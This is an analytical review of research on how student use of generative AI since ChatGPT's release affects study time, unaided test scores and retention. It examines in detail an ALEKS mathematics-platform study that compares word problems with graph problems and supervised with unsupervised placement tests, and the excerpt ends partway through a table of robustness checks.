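# Generative AI, Learning Time and Retention: What Has Been Measured Since ChatGPT's Release

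## What has to be measured: time, unaided performance and retention

Generative AI is software that produces text, code or images in response to requests in ordinary language. It became available to most students in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could use for free to explain a concept, draft an essay or work through a mathematics problem. Since then, researchers have studied whether students who use such tools spend less time on learning tasks, and how much those students know when they have to work without them. A student can finish sooner and hand in better work but still know less a month later.

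Students now commonly use generative AI to study. From the 2025 round of PISA, its test of 15-year-olds, the OECD reported that 46% of students in its mostly wealthy member countries use AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. About one in five use them almost daily for schoolwork, according to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026), which polled 1,054 full-time British undergraduates in December 2025, found that 95% used AI in some way, up from 66% in the 2024 edition, and that 94% had used it to prepare assessed work.

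Figures for American teenagers are lower but rising fast. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, found that 54% of US 13- to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot for help with schoolwork by autumn 2025. Pew's 2024 figure was 26%, according to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026), but the earlier question covered only ChatGPT, so some of the doubling comes from the change in wording. The research organisation RAND asked specifically about homework and found that use rose between May and December 2025 from 49% to 63% among high-school students and from 30% to 46% among middle-school students, as K-12 Dive reported. In a national survey reported in Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), 70% of teenagers used AI for schoolwork.

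These headline shares count students with very different habits together. In the Pew survey, 10% of teenagers did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, while 44% did some or a little. Of the British undergraduates, 61% had asked AI to explain a concept and 12% had put AI-generated text directly into assessed work (up from 3% in 2024). The latter is outsourcing, which means having AI do the task in place of the learner. There is no reason to expect that asking for a second explanation and handing over the essay have the same effect on learning.

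### Why saved time means something different in study

Economists who study AI in offices usually count saved time as a gain. If a consultant writes an equally good report in half the time, the client gets the same value and the firm can use the remaining time for other work. Homework is different because the teacher already knows the answers and wants the student to learn, which depends partly on the student's own effort. As Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) write in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, for students, "completing these tasks efficiently is not the goal; learning from them is."

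Saving time with a chatbot doesn't always reduce learning, because some tasks, such as retyping a reference list or hunting for a definition, teach very little. Employees also build skill by doing their tasks, so the contrast between study and work is not sharp. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, point out that much of the research on AI and productivity measures performance while the AI is available. Few of those studies then test what workers can do without it.

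### Four outcomes

Learning time is the time a learner spends on a problem, an assignment or a study session; many papers call it time on task. Assisted performance is the score on work done while AI is available, usually homework or a take-home essay. An unaided test is one the learner takes without AI, whether minutes or months after learning. Retention is what the learner can still recall or do on an unaided test after a delay. A retention figure should be reported with its delay, since remembering something for a week is much easier than remembering it for two years.

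Researchers prefer to measure unaided performance with proctored tests, in which supervision restricts the use of AI, because a high score on an unsupervised online test may reflect AI assistance.

A hypothetical student, Lena, studies two statistics units of equal length and difficulty, one without AI and the other with a chatbot open.

| | Unit without AI | Unit with chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Learning time | 60 minutes | 42 minutes |
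| Homework score | 70% | 92% |
| Unaided test, next day | 66% | 68% |
| Unaided test, four weeks later | 55% | 45% |

Lena's teacher, who sees the homework, would conclude that the chatbot helped a great deal. A researcher who tested her the next day would find that she knew about as much after spending 30% less time, which looks like a gain. The four-week test shows a loss of 10 points. All three findings are correct, so a study that used only one of these measures could reach a favorable or unfavorable conclusion depending on which it used.

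### Learning less and forgetting faster

Lena knew slightly more at the end of the chatbot unit than at the end of the other one, but she then lost 23 points in four weeks instead of 11. Suppose her classmate Omar matches her scores in the unit without AI and also gets 45% four weeks after the chatbot unit, but scored only 56% the day after it. Omar lost the usual 11 points, but he had learned less to begin with. A researcher who had only the four-week test would see the same results for both students and could not tell which one needed to work harder at the start and which needed to review later.

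To tell the two apart, a study has to give students who learned with AI and students who learned without it an unaided test straight after learning and another, equally difficult, after a delay. Contractor and Reyes did this in an experiment that held study time fixed, testing students immediately and again about a week later. But taking a test is also a form of study. Strömberg and colleagues cite a 2006 finding by Roediger and Karpicke that practice testing improves retention, so an early test may partly reduce the forgetting that the later test is meant to measure. A study can avoid this by randomly assigning some students to take only the later test.

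A lower score on an ordinary monthly school exam could mean that students learned less initially, forgot more afterwards, or both, because the exam covers some material from the day before and some from four weeks earlier.

### Hours and what each hour teaches

What a student learns from an assignment depends on how long the student works and on what each hour yields:

learning = hours × learning per hour

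Contractor and Reyes treat time allocation and "learning productivity" as two separate margins. If a student gains 12 points on an unaided test from three hours of study, learning per hour is 4 points.

If AI cuts study time by 30%, each remaining hour must yield 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 times as much learning, a rise of about 43%, for the student to learn as much as before. For a cut of size c, the required rise is c/(1 − c), which is always larger than the cut. It is 11% for a 10% cut and 100% for a 50% cut. If learning per hour does not change, total learning falls by 30%. If learning per hour drops by 20% because the chatbot also takes over some of the thinking, the student learns 44% less, since 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. A 30% cut is plausible, because Strömberg and colleagues report a fall of that size in homework time from schools in a Chinese county.

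Learning per hour is, by definition, learning divided by hours, so no experiment could refute the formula, and calculating it requires an unaided test to measure learning.

Total time also doesn't show which part of the work was shortened. For example, an hour of homework might include 20 minutes of copying out and 40 minutes of solving problems. A student who skips 18 minutes of the copying spends 30% less time and probably learns just as much. Skipping 18 minutes of the solving saves the same amount of time but removes 45% of the work that teaches. Average learning per hour rises in the first case and may well fall in the second.

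Students may spend the time they save on other schoolwork. A student who finishes history sooner may spend longer on chemistry, and a study that covers only history will record the loss but miss the gain. Or the student may do more problems in the same evening, so time per problem falls but total study time doesn't change. Data from one subject or platform will usually miss these shifts, so a fall in time per task is weaker evidence than a fall in total study time.

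### How researchers record time

Outside a laboratory, researchers have to measure study time from digital traces or people's memories, and each source is prone to different errors.

Learning platforms log how long a student spends on each problem. The logs are detailed and do not depend on students reporting their time honestly, but they can count time when a problem is open and the student is away as time spent working. Suppose nine students each take 10 minutes over a problem and a tenth leaves the page open for three hours. The average is 27 minutes. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), a study of a mathematics platform, averages the logarithm of time instead, which would lower the typical figure in this example to about 13 minutes. Idle time largely drops out of a comparison if it is equally common before and after AI. But AI could reduce idle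 time along with study time, because a student who pastes in an answer within a minute has little opportunity to leave the problem idle. The logs would then overstate the loss of study. Logs can also miss study time. If a student submits a copied answer and then spends ten minutes reading the chatbot's explanation, the platform records none of those ten minutes.

Submission timestamps are a coarser measure of time. Strömberg and colleagues measure the time from when a student retrieves an assignment to when they submit it, including any breaks. They concede that the measure is imperfect but call it a reasonable proxy for averages. They can largely rule out overlap between assignments, because 99% of students in a subsample with fuller records submitted one assignment before opening the next.

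Self-reports cover work on paper and in books, which platforms don't record. In the PISA survey, students reported about 1.4 hours of homework a day in 2025, about 11% less than in 2022. But people remember durations badly and tend to give answers that sound respectable. The second problem is probably worse where AI is involved. Dartmouth (2026) surveyed 1,003 US college students, of whom 11% said they used AI to find answers to problem sets and 49% said they thought their peers did. The two questions differ, so the figures need not match, but a gap that wide suggests that students understate their own use, overstate their peers' use, or both. Rismanchian and colleagues describe behavioural evidence of understatement from an earlier study of 70 undergraduates, in which more than half of those with clear patterns of AI use denied it. Students who hide their AI use also have reason to overstate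 their study time.

### Comparisons and units

Even good measures need something to compare them with. Schleicher (2026), in *PISA 2025*, reports that students who did not use AI for tasks such as summarising or drafting texts scored around 20 points higher in science than those who did, a difference of roughly a year of schooling. He adds that AI use may not have caused the gap, since struggling students may be more likely to use AI. In Thailand the gap was reversed, and students who used AI for drafting weekly or daily scored 24 points higher. Comparing all students before and after 2022 is no more reliable, because schools were also recovering from the pandemic.

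Researchers usually try to correct for this with difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a less affected group. Suppose students' average time on word problems fell from 10 minutes before ChatGPT to 7 minutes now, while their average time on graph problems, which are harder to give to a chatbot, fell from 12 minutes to 11. The estimated effect of AI is the difference between the two changes, −3 − (−1) = −2 minutes. The other minute would have disappeared anyway, perhaps because the platform became easier to use.

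This method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without AI, outcomes for both kinds of problem would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can check whether the two moved together in earlier years, but not whether they would have continued to do so without AI. If students also use AI on some of the graph problems, the method will understate the effect. Rismanchian and colleagues compare types of problem in this way, whereas Strömberg and colleagues compare students who took up AI with students who never did.

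Studies often report results on right and wrong answers as odds ratios. The odds of a correct answer are p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of getting it right, and the odds ratio is the factor that multiplies those odds. A student who answers 80% of questions correctly has odds of 4. Rismanchian and colleagues estimate an odds ratio of 0.75 for retention on word problems, which would lower those odds to 3, or 75% correct. For a student who starts at 50%, the same ratio leads to about 43%. A "25% decline in the odds" is therefore a drop of some 5 to 7 percentage points over this range, and reading it as a 25-point drop greatly overstates the effect.

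Effects on test scores are usually reported in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. If an exam's SD is 20 points, a fall of 5 points is 0.25 SD, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 40th percentile. This unit lets researchers compare different tests, but the result depends on which SD they divide by. Averages over many subjects differ less between students than marks in a single subject do, because strong and weak subjects partly cancel out. Strömberg and colleagues find that averaging over seven to nine subjects roughly halves the SD. If the SD falls from 20 to 10, the same 5 points become 0.5 SD, so an effect in their units looks about twice as large as it would in the single-subject units of most other studies.

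## Study time on word problems and graph problems

Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 3,197,803 records of students learning topics on ALEKS, McGraw Hill's online mathematics platform, which more than four million students use each year. The records run from the third quarter of 2015 to the third quarter of 2025 and cover courses from Grade 5 to College Algebra. The researchers compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that a student solves by manipulating a graph on screen. By the end of the period, time on word problems had fallen by 26.9% among college students and 31.3% among high-school students, relative to time on graph problems. The change was much smaller among younger students.

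These are fitted figures for the last quarter in the data. The average change over the whole period since ChatGPT's release is less than half as large.

### The platform and its two kinds of problem

An ALEKS course consists of several hundred narrow topics. *A practical perspective on knowledge space theory* (Cosyn, Uzun and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "Solving a word problem with two unknowns using a linear equation". Each topic contains many exercises of equal difficulty, and the student gets a new one each time. An opening assessment estimates which topics the student already knows and which they are ready to learn. The student picks a topic they are ready to learn and practises it, with feedback and explanations available, until the software counts it as learned. ALEKS mostly avoids multiple choice, so students usually have to type or draw the answer and seldom get it right by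 guessing.

In an invented word problem on that topic, a group of 14 people pays $88 to enter a museum that charges $8 per adult and $5 per child, and the student must find the number of adults. A student working alone has to turn the story into the equation 8a + 5(14 − a) = 88 and solve it to get a = 6. With a chatbot, the student can paste in the problem and enter the answer a few seconds later. Rismanchian and colleagues call such topics AI-susceptible.

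In an AI-resistant topic, the student has to read a displayed figure or operate a plotting tool. For example, the student might have to draw the parabola y = x² − 4x + 3 by placing its lowest point at (2, −1) and a second point at (0, 3). A chatbot could supply those coordinates, but the student can't paste a graph into the answer box. In FutureEd's republished column *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*, the education reporter Jill Barshay explains that even a student who uploads a screenshot still has to recreate the graph with the platform's tools.

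One of the researchers labelled a random sample of 100 topics as AI-susceptible, AI-resistant or "other", the last for topics that fit neither description cleanly. A language model then labelled the same 100 topics and matched the researcher on 86% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance, was 0.79, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The team used the model to label all the remaining topics and dropped those in the "other" group.

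With 86% agreement, some labels are probably wrong. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that such errors make their estimates too small, provided the errors are unrelated to how learning times changed after 2022. That condition is plausible, because the language model labeled each topic using only its content and format, without timing data. If 7% of the topics in each group belonged in the other, each group's average would include a little of the other group's trend, and a true gap of 30% would appear as about 26% (30 × (1 − 0.07 − 0.07) = 25.8).

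A harder problem, which perfect labels would not solve, is that word problems differ from graph problems in many ways besides how easily a chatbot can do them. Any of those differences might have begun to affect study time after 2022. The two categories also leave out a good deal of school mathematics. Solving a compound inequality, another ALEKS topic that Cosyn and colleagues mention, involves neither a story nor a graph, but a student can paste it into a chatbot just as easily as a word problem.

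### The regression, term by term

For each topic, the researchers averaged the logarithm of learning time in every calendar quarter. They then fitted one equation separately to each age group:

average log time = topic effect + quarter effect + β × (AI-susceptible × quarters since release) + error

The topic effect is a constant for each topic. It accounts for lasting differences in difficulty and format, so a topic that has always taken students ten minutes doesn't distort the comparison with one that has always taken three.

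The quarter effect is a constant for each calendar quarter and is the same for all topics. It covers anything that speeds up or slows down work on both kinds of problem equally, such as the start of the school year or a faster website.

In the last term, "AI-susceptible" equals 1 for word problems and 0 for graph problems. "Quarters since release" stays at 0 until ChatGPT appears in late 2022, then rises by one each quarter, reaching 11 in the third quarter of 2025. The slope β is the change per quarter in the gap between the two kinds of problem. It is a difference-in-differences estimate in which the effect grows with time, which suits a technology that students took up gradually. It also assumes that the change is linear in the logarithm, and the researchers tested this assumption.

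The researchers gave more weight to topics with more attempts in a quarter. They also clustered the standard errors by topic, so they did not count forty quarterly averages for one topic as forty independent pieces of evidence.

The equation has no term for individual students. Rismanchian and colleagues describe their design as a comparison within students, but their model compares topic averages, which can shift when different students attempt the topics. This can happen in ALEKS because instructors choose which topics go into a course and students choose among those they are ready for. If quick students became a larger share of those attempting word problems but not of those attempting graph problems, the gap would widen even if nobody changed how they worked.

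### Results by age

| Course level | Records | Word topics / graph topics | β per quarter | Gap at the eleventh quarter | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | 277,900 | 115 / 38 | −0.0012 | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Middle school | 761,190 | 324 / 193 | −0.0086 | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| High school | 923,604 | 280 / 219 | −0.0341 | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| College Algebra | 1,235,109 | 134 / 200 | −0.0284 | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

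To get from the slope to the percentage for college, multiply by eleven quarters and undo the logarithm:

exp(11 × −0.0284) − 1 = exp(−0.3124) − 1 ≈ 0.732 − 1 = −26.8%

The reported −26.9% comes from the same calculation with the unrounded slope, −0.02844. Time on word problems fell by 2.8% per quarter relative to time on graph problems, which compounds to about 27% over eleven quarters.

Rismanchian and colleagues detected no change in Grade 5, but the interval extends to −8.8%, almost the middle-school estimate, so it does not rule out a change of nearly that size. If the groups are independent and their standard errors are accurate, the Grade 5 and middle-school slopes differ by no more than chance could produce, as do the high-school and college slopes. The middle-school and high-school slopes differ by about five standard errors. The data therefore support a divide between younger and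 older students better than they support a steady increase with age.

The researchers attribute the divide to older students doing more of their work alone and with less oversight. The difference in task length seems too small to explain it. The typical high-school topic took only about 16% longer than the typical Grade 5 topic, so the younger children had nearly as much time to save by using a chatbot. The 16% figure is based on average logarithms, which pool word and graph problems over the whole decade.

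The college results cover only one course, College Algebra. Cosyn and colleagues describe it as often a graduation requirement for students outside science and engineering, which suggests that many students take it reluctantly. Students who chose to study mathematics may behave differently.

### What the 27% refers to

The headline figures are fitted gaps at the eleventh quarter, and they are larger than the average gap since ChatGPT's release. The same fitted line puts the college gap at only about 16% in the sixth quarter. Rismanchian and colleagues also fitted a step model, which assumes a single drop at release and no further change. Its estimates, −10.0% for college and −13.9% for high school, are closer to an average over the period, so they better indicate how much less time students spent on word problems over those three years. The headline figures are better for judging the size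 of the gap by autumn 2025, if the straight line is right.

These figures are also relative to time on graph problems. A gap of −26.9% could mean that time on word problems fell by 26.9% while time on graph problems stayed the same, or that the two fell by about 34% and 10%. Press accounts differ in how they report the 31% and 27%. Toppo (2026), in *The End of Homework?*, describes them as declines compared with graph problems, while FutureEd presents them as falls in the time itself, from about four minutes per word problem to less than three. The two readings are nearly the same if graph times did not change. Rismanchian and colleagues state that graph times were stable in every age group, but the regression estimates only the gap between the two problem types.

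An abstract for an April 2026 conference session, *Evidence of Students Resorting to GenAI*, appears to describe the same project and gives some support on this point. It reports that time on text problems in high school and College Algebra fell by more than 20% on average from its level before generative AI, while time on graphing problems barely changed. That drop is well above the step model's 10.0% and 13.9%. The figures may differ because the step model measures the change relative to graph problems, while the abstract compares times before and after, but the abstract has too little detail to explain the difference.

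Using the logarithm of study time limits the effect of idle time, but it gives more weight to students who finish in seconds. Suppose every word problem used to take four minutes, and now about 11% of attempts take 15 seconds while the rest still take four minutes. The log-based average falls by 27%, the same as the college result, while the ordinary average falls by only 11%, to about 3 minutes 35 seconds. If every student instead took 27% less time, both averages would fall by 27%.

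FutureEd reports that the researchers believe some students who spend only seconds on word problems are pulling the averages down. If so, most students may have changed little while a minority almost entirely stopped doing the problems. The published averages would also fit a whole class working somewhat faster, which a teacher would respond to quite differently. A table showing the share of attempts that took under 30 seconds, before and after 2022, would help a lot in deciding between the two explanations.

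### An earlier trend in the other direction

Difference-in-differences relies on parallel trends, which the older groups lacked even before ChatGPT. Between 2016 and 2022, time on word problems rose relative to time on graph problems by about 0.7% per quarter in college and 0.5% in high school, and a formal test rejects parallel trends for both groups. Rismanchian and colleagues call this drift small, but at the college rate it compounds to roughly 20% over seven years.

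The earlier drift was upward, so if it would have continued without ChatGPT, the main estimates understate the later fall. Adjusting for the drift gives gaps of −35.8% for college and −37.0% for high school. The researchers keep the unadjusted figures as their main result and warn that the drift looks partly cyclical, so extending it forward is a strong assumption.

Students had been getting slower on word problems, and that trend might also have reversed around 2022 for reasons unrelated to AI. A reversal at the earlier college rate would produce a gap of only about 7.5% after eleven quarters. Even if all seven years of drift had reversed in under three years, time on word problems would have fallen by only about 18%. The earlier trend therefore makes the exact size of the effect uncertain, but it was too slow to account for most of it. Because of this drift, Rismanchian and colleagues treat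 the learning-time estimates only as supporting evidence and base their main causal claims on a college placement test, where they found no such earlier trend.

They also ran placebo tests, using only data from before 2023 and treating 2018, 2019, 2020 or 2021 as the year of the break. Ideally, a placebo test shows no effect. These showed small positive slopes, from +0.0071 down to +0.0048 for college, which is the same upward drift, and none of the false dates produced a fall.

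### The shape of the decline

The researchers tried three shapes besides a straight line to describe what happened after release. The choice of shape considerably affects the gap at the eleventh quarter.

| Model of the change after release | College Algebra | High school |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | −10.0% | −13.9% |
| Straight line (main estimate) | −26.9% | −31.3% |
| S-curve | −27.1% | −30.4% |
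| Straight line, adjusted for the earlier trend | −35.8% | −37.0% |
| Quadratic | −42.2% | −41.7% |

The quadratic fits both groups better than the step, the straight line or the S-curve, even after a penalty for its extra parameter, but Rismanchian and colleagues reject it. The fitted curve for college is 0.0261t − 0.0069t², where t is the number of quarters since release. It puts time on word problems, relative to graph problems, about 2.5% above its old level after two quarters, back at that level just before the fourth, 21% below it after eight and 42% below it after eleven. The researchers argue that the spread of AI should not make students slower on word problems for most of a year, and that the curve probably reflects the earlier upward drift.

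They are probably right about the rise, but they give too little attention to the slow start. Little change in the first year followed by a faster decline is what one would expect if students took time to adopt the tools. The S-curve, which begins slowly and never goes up, also fits better than the straight line in both groups, and it ends in almost the same place. The low step estimate is also consistent with this, since a single drop averages the quiet early quarters with the later ones. A gap of around 27% to 31% by late 2025 looks like a fairly secure minimum if the comparison between the two kinds of problem is sound. How the gap developed is less clear, and −2.8% per quarter shouldn't be taken as a steady rate that will continue.

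Moving the start date has little effect on the final figure. If the college decline begins in the third quarter of 2023, the slope steepens to −0.0370, but only eight quarters remain, so the total change is exp(8 × −0.0370) − 1, or −25.6%. The results also hardly change when the researchers leave out the pandemic quarters, the last quarter or rarely used topics. Fitting the model to 1.23 million individual college attempts instead of quarterly averages gives −27.2%.

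### Could the result be chance?

To find out how often chance alone would produce such a slope, the researchers randomly shuffled the "AI-susceptible" and "AI-resistant" labels among topics and re-estimated the slope, repeating this 1,000 times. For both high school and college, fewer than one shuffle in a thousand gave a slope as large as the actual one. The same was true when they shuffled labels only among topics that had taken students similar amounts of time before 2023, so differences between longer and shorter topics are unlikely to explain the result.

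Shuffling the labels shows that the split between word problems and graph problems matters, but it can't show that AI is the reason, because the two types also differ in other ways, such as whether students read a story or draw with coordinates.

One check, a wild-cluster bootstrap, gave a very different result. It creates artificial data sets in which the true slope is zero by randomly flipping the signs of each topic's errors. The p-value is the share of these data sets that yield a result at least as extreme as the real one, so a small p-value would support the finding. Rismanchian and colleagues got p-values near 1 for both groups. Taken literally, this would mean that nearly every artificial data set without an effect gave a result at least as extreme as the real one.

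The paper discloses this and calls the test uninformative, on the grounds that the quarter effects absorb virtually all the variation in the AI term and leave too little for the bootstrap. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's equation. Quarter effects apply equally to both kinds of problem, so they can remove only variation the two share. If every topic appeared in every quarter with equal weight, the share of variation left over would equal the share of topics that are graph problems, or about 60% for College Algebra and 44% for high school. The real data are less balanced, but that seems unlikely to reduce the share to almost nothing.

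Still, the college slope is about six standard errors from zero, or more than four when the researchers also allow for errors common to a whole quarter. Given this and the shuffling test, it is more likely that the bootstrap ran incorrectly than that there is no effect. Someone with the data should rerun the bootstrap.

### What the logs leave out

The researchers did not observe students using AI, because ALEKS records only what happens inside ALEKS. They report that McGraw Hill added no generative-AI tutoring, hints or solutions to the learning module during the period, which rules out one possible cause within the platform. Their best evidence that outside AI is responsible is that the same gap appeared on the placement test when students worked unsupervised, but not when they were supervised.

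Even if AI is the cause, we can't tell from time alone how students used it. Some may have pasted in the problem and copied the answer, while others may have asked for a hint and then solved it themselves more quickly than before. Rismanchian told FutureEd that using AI as a tutor should lengthen the time on a problem. That seems right for a tutor that withholds the answer, but a clear explanation can also save time by clearing up a student's confusion.

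Rismanchian and colleagues report time per topic, but they also do not report total study time per student or what students did with any time they saved. In 2018–19, according to Cosyn and colleagues, the average College Algebra student spent 31.4 hours in ALEKS and learned 145 topics. If a third of those hours went to word problems, a 27% cut in that time would save about 2.8 hours, or 9% of the total, for a student who learned the same number of topics. Total study time would not fall if the student used the saved time to cover more topics.

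Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, and the fifth, Rismanchian, is a doctoral student who has been an intern there. One of the four, Eric Cosyn, co-founded ALEKS, as Toppo notes. It is unclear which way these ties might bias the work. The finding that students rush through much of the product's content is bad publicity for the company, but the researchers' preferred remedy is to add interactive problems, which the company already sells. McGraw Hill holds the logs, but the researchers offer anonymised data on request, so an outside team could in principle rerun the bootstrap and count the attempts that lasted only seconds.

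## Supervised and unsupervised tests: was AI the cause, and was less retained?

Rismanchian and colleagues compared supervised and unsupervised results on a college placement test that students take either remotely or in a testing centre. Students got faster at word problems, relative to graph problems, only when nobody was supervising them. This is what we would expect if students were using chatbots to solve the problems, because a supervisor would stop them. Clearer wording or better teaching should have made them faster in supervised tests too.

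The researchers also found that, in proctored tests, students' scores on word problems fell relative to their scores on graph problems, which suggests that students now know less of the mathematics that word problems teach. This comparison has only 6,698 answers and is much less certain than the timing comparison, which draws on 12.2 million answers and is hard to explain without AI.

### The placement test

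The test is called ALEKS PPL, for Placement, Preparation and Learning. More than 400 US colleges use it to decide which mathematics course a new student can start in. A student who places too low may have to take a course that earns no credit, which delays the degree and adds to its cost. Each test has 30 questions, and students can answer "I don't know". According to Campus Technology's *McGraw-Hill Education Launches Adaptive Math Placement Platform* (2013), each college chooses whether to offer the test online or on campus under supervision.

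Students usually take a first test without supervision. The software scores it and lets them practise, and the college then places them using a second test. Rules differ between colleges. At the University of Illinois, an early user, students took the test unsupervised, at home or on campus. Those who scored too low could retake it, with or without first studying in ALEKS or some other way, according to *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces* (2015).

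Rismanchian and colleagues count a test as proctored if the student took it in a campus testing centre with a human supervisor, and as unproctored if the student took it remotely with nobody watching in real time.

### Response times

The researchers fitted the same kind of equation they used for learning time, once to proctored answers and once to unproctored ones. Both sets cover the same 70 questions.

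| | Unproctored | Proctored |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 7.7 million | 4.5 million |
| Change per quarter in log time, word problems relative to graph problems | −0.0112 | −0.0000065 |
| Gap at the eleventh quarter | −11.6% | about 0% |
| 95% interval | −16.3% to −6.5% | −3.0% to +3.1% |
| Share of random label shuffles with as large a slope | below 0.1% | 99.8% |

On a question that used to take two minutes, a fall of 11.6% would save about 14 seconds. The proctored estimate is almost exactly zero, but its interval allows for a change of about 3% either way. The argument depends on the difference between the two slopes. If the two estimates are independent, that difference is nearly four standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

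These results also avoid the main weakness of the learning-time data, which is that students were already slowing down on word problems relative to graph problems before 2022. The researchers found no such trend on the placement test, with or without supervision.

As with learning time, the wild-cluster bootstrap conflicts with the other checks. The researchers dismiss its result for the unproctored slope (p = 0.496) as uninformative but accept its result for the proctored slope (p = 0.995) as support for a zero effect. Both analyses use the same questions and the same equation, so if the bootstrap is uninformative for one, it is probably uninformative for the other. The proctored interval is narrow in any case, so the evidence for a zero effect there depends little on the bootstrap.

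The conference abstract *Evidence of Students Resorting to GenAI* reports a simpler before-and-after comparison of response times for correct answers. Unproctored times fell by an average of 5% across all problem types, while proctored times rose negligibly.

A proctor also stops students from phoning a friend, checking their notes or searching for the answer online, so the comparison shows only that students saved time with some kind of help that supervision prevents. But such help was already available in 2019, and it is hard to see why students would use it more after 2022, mainly for word problems. The arrival of chatbots fits both the timing and the type of problem. If students working at home had become less patient in general, that would explain the gap between supervised and unsupervised tests, but it wouldn't explain why the change was mainly in word problems unless they had lost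 patience with those in particular.

The 11.6% fall is less than half the 26.9% fall in learning time in College Algebra. Some students who would use AI for practice may hesitate to use it on a test that could place them in a course that is too hard.

### Why most of the scores had to go

ALEKS PPL is adaptive: it chooses each question based on the student's earlier answers. This makes scores hard to compare over time. If the software started giving a word problem mostly to weaker students, the share of correct answers to that problem would fall even if students knew as much as before. AI use could itself cause such a shift by changing the answers that the software uses to choose the next question.

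The software assigns about one question in 30, called an "extra" question, at random instead of adaptively. Rismanchian and colleagues used only these questions for their main estimates of retention, and only from the second test, after students had had a chance to practise. The data run from the third quarter of 2020 to the fourth quarter of 2025.

Random assignment removes the bias from adaptive selection but leaves few answers. The 6,698 proctored answers are spread over 66 questions and 22 quarters, an average of fewer than five per question per quarter, and there are only 3,223 unproctored answers.

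The equation has the same terms as the one for time, but its outcome is the log odds of a correct answer. For proctored tests, the slope β is −0.0260, which over eleven quarters gives an odds ratio of exp(11 × −0.0260) ≈ 0.75, with a 95% interval of 0.56 to 0.98. For unproctored tests, β is +0.0561, and the odds ratio over the same period is exp(11 × 0.0561) ≈ 1.85. The reported p-value of 0.021 implies a 95% interval of very roughly 1.1 to 3.1.

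If scores on graph problems did not change, these ratios would mean that a student who used to get 80% of word problems right would now get 75% right on a proctored test and 88% on an unproctored one. The interval for the proctored test runs from 69% to just under 80%, so the loss could be serious or almost nothing.

### What the opposite signs rule out

A general decline in mathematical skill, perhaps because of the pandemic, should lower scores on both kinds of problem, and the quarter effects would absorb it. A decline in skill at word problems alone, perhaps because schools taught fewer of them, would affect the comparison, but it should lower scores at home as well as in the testing centre. A software change that made word problems harder should also lower scores in both places. None of these would raise unsupervised scores on word problems, whereas chatbot use would.

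Rismanchian and colleagues conclude from this that only a cause that depends on supervision could produce both results. That holds if there was a single cause, but there could have been two. Suppose students' reading got worse for reasons unrelated to AI. They would then do worse on word problems in a proctored test, but at home they could use a chatbot, which would raise their scores above the old level. The two sets of scores would move in opposite directions, as they do in the data, even though AI had not reduced what anyone learned.

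The two slopes differ by about three standard errors if the estimates are independent, which is stronger evidence than either slope gives alone. But much of that gap could come from students using AI during unproctored tests. A sharp rise in unproctored scores would have produced a large gap even if proctored scores had not changed. The gap therefore strengthens the case that students use AI when they can, but only the fall in proctored scores can show that they know less.

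The education blogger Joanne Jacobs accepts the researchers' explanation and describes a class in which students who scored in the 90s on the midterm fell to the 50s on the final. The instructor blamed AI and said he would never give another take-home exam. If he is right, AI had inflated the midterm scores, but we still don't know whether his students knew less at the end of the course than students in earlier years.

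### A fall to 75% or to 60%?

FutureEd reports a much larger loss. It says that students historically answered about 80% of these word problems correctly in proctored tests and that this fell to about 60% after ChatGPT, "a roughly 25 percent reduction in the odds". These figures don't match, because a fall from 80% to 60% takes the odds from 4 to 1.5, an odds ratio of 0.375 and a reduction of 62.5%. FutureEd may have confused the odds with the score, since 60 is 25% less than 80.

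The 80% and 60% probably come from a chart in the paper, which the article reproduces. The chart shows the share of correct answers by year. The researchers describe proctored scores as falling for word problems and roughly flat for graph problems. They calculated a score for each question and then averaged those scores, so a question with five answers counts as much as one with fifty. Their regression, however, gives more weight to questions with more answers.

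The yearly average can also change because some questions have no answers in a given year. Suppose one word problem has a steady 90% success rate and another a steady 60%. The average is 75% in a year with answers to both and 60% in a year with answers only to the harder one. The regression avoids this problem by comparing success rates on the same question across years.

It also measures the change relative to graph problems and fits a smooth line through all the quarters. An unusually bad final year would sharply lower the last point on a chart of yearly averages but would move the line much less. If graph scores were flat, subtracting them would explain little of the discrepancy, so the other differences would have to explain most of it.

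Averaging over easy and hard questions can't explain it, because averaging makes the fall smaller. If two word problems have success rates of 95% and 65%, the average is 80%. An odds ratio of 0.75 on each lowers the rates to about 93.4% and 58.2%, so the average falls by 4.2 points, compared with 5 points for a single problem with an 80% success rate.

A ratio of 0.375 is well below 0.56, the lower end of the researchers' interval. The 20-point fall may be a fair reading of the chart, but it shouldn't be used as the estimated effect of AI.

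FutureEd also says the higher unproctored scores came from practice sessions, and that the students did worse when they "later took a proctored placement test". In the paper, the unproctored scores come from placement tests that students took without supervision. Its two estimates compare separate sets of tests rather than following students from practice to a proctored test.

### How firm is the proctored result?

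The main p-value for the fall in proctored scores is 0.037. The researchers also ran several other checks. The last figure in this table follows from their estimate and standard error for a one-time drop.

| Method | p-value |
|---|---|
| Standard errors clustered by question (main result) | 0.037 |
| Standard errors clustered by question and quarter | 0.031 |
| Shuffling labels among all questions | 0.056 |
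| Shuffling labels among questions of similar difficulty | 0.027 |
| Single drop at ChatGPT's release instead of a steady decline | about 0.064 |

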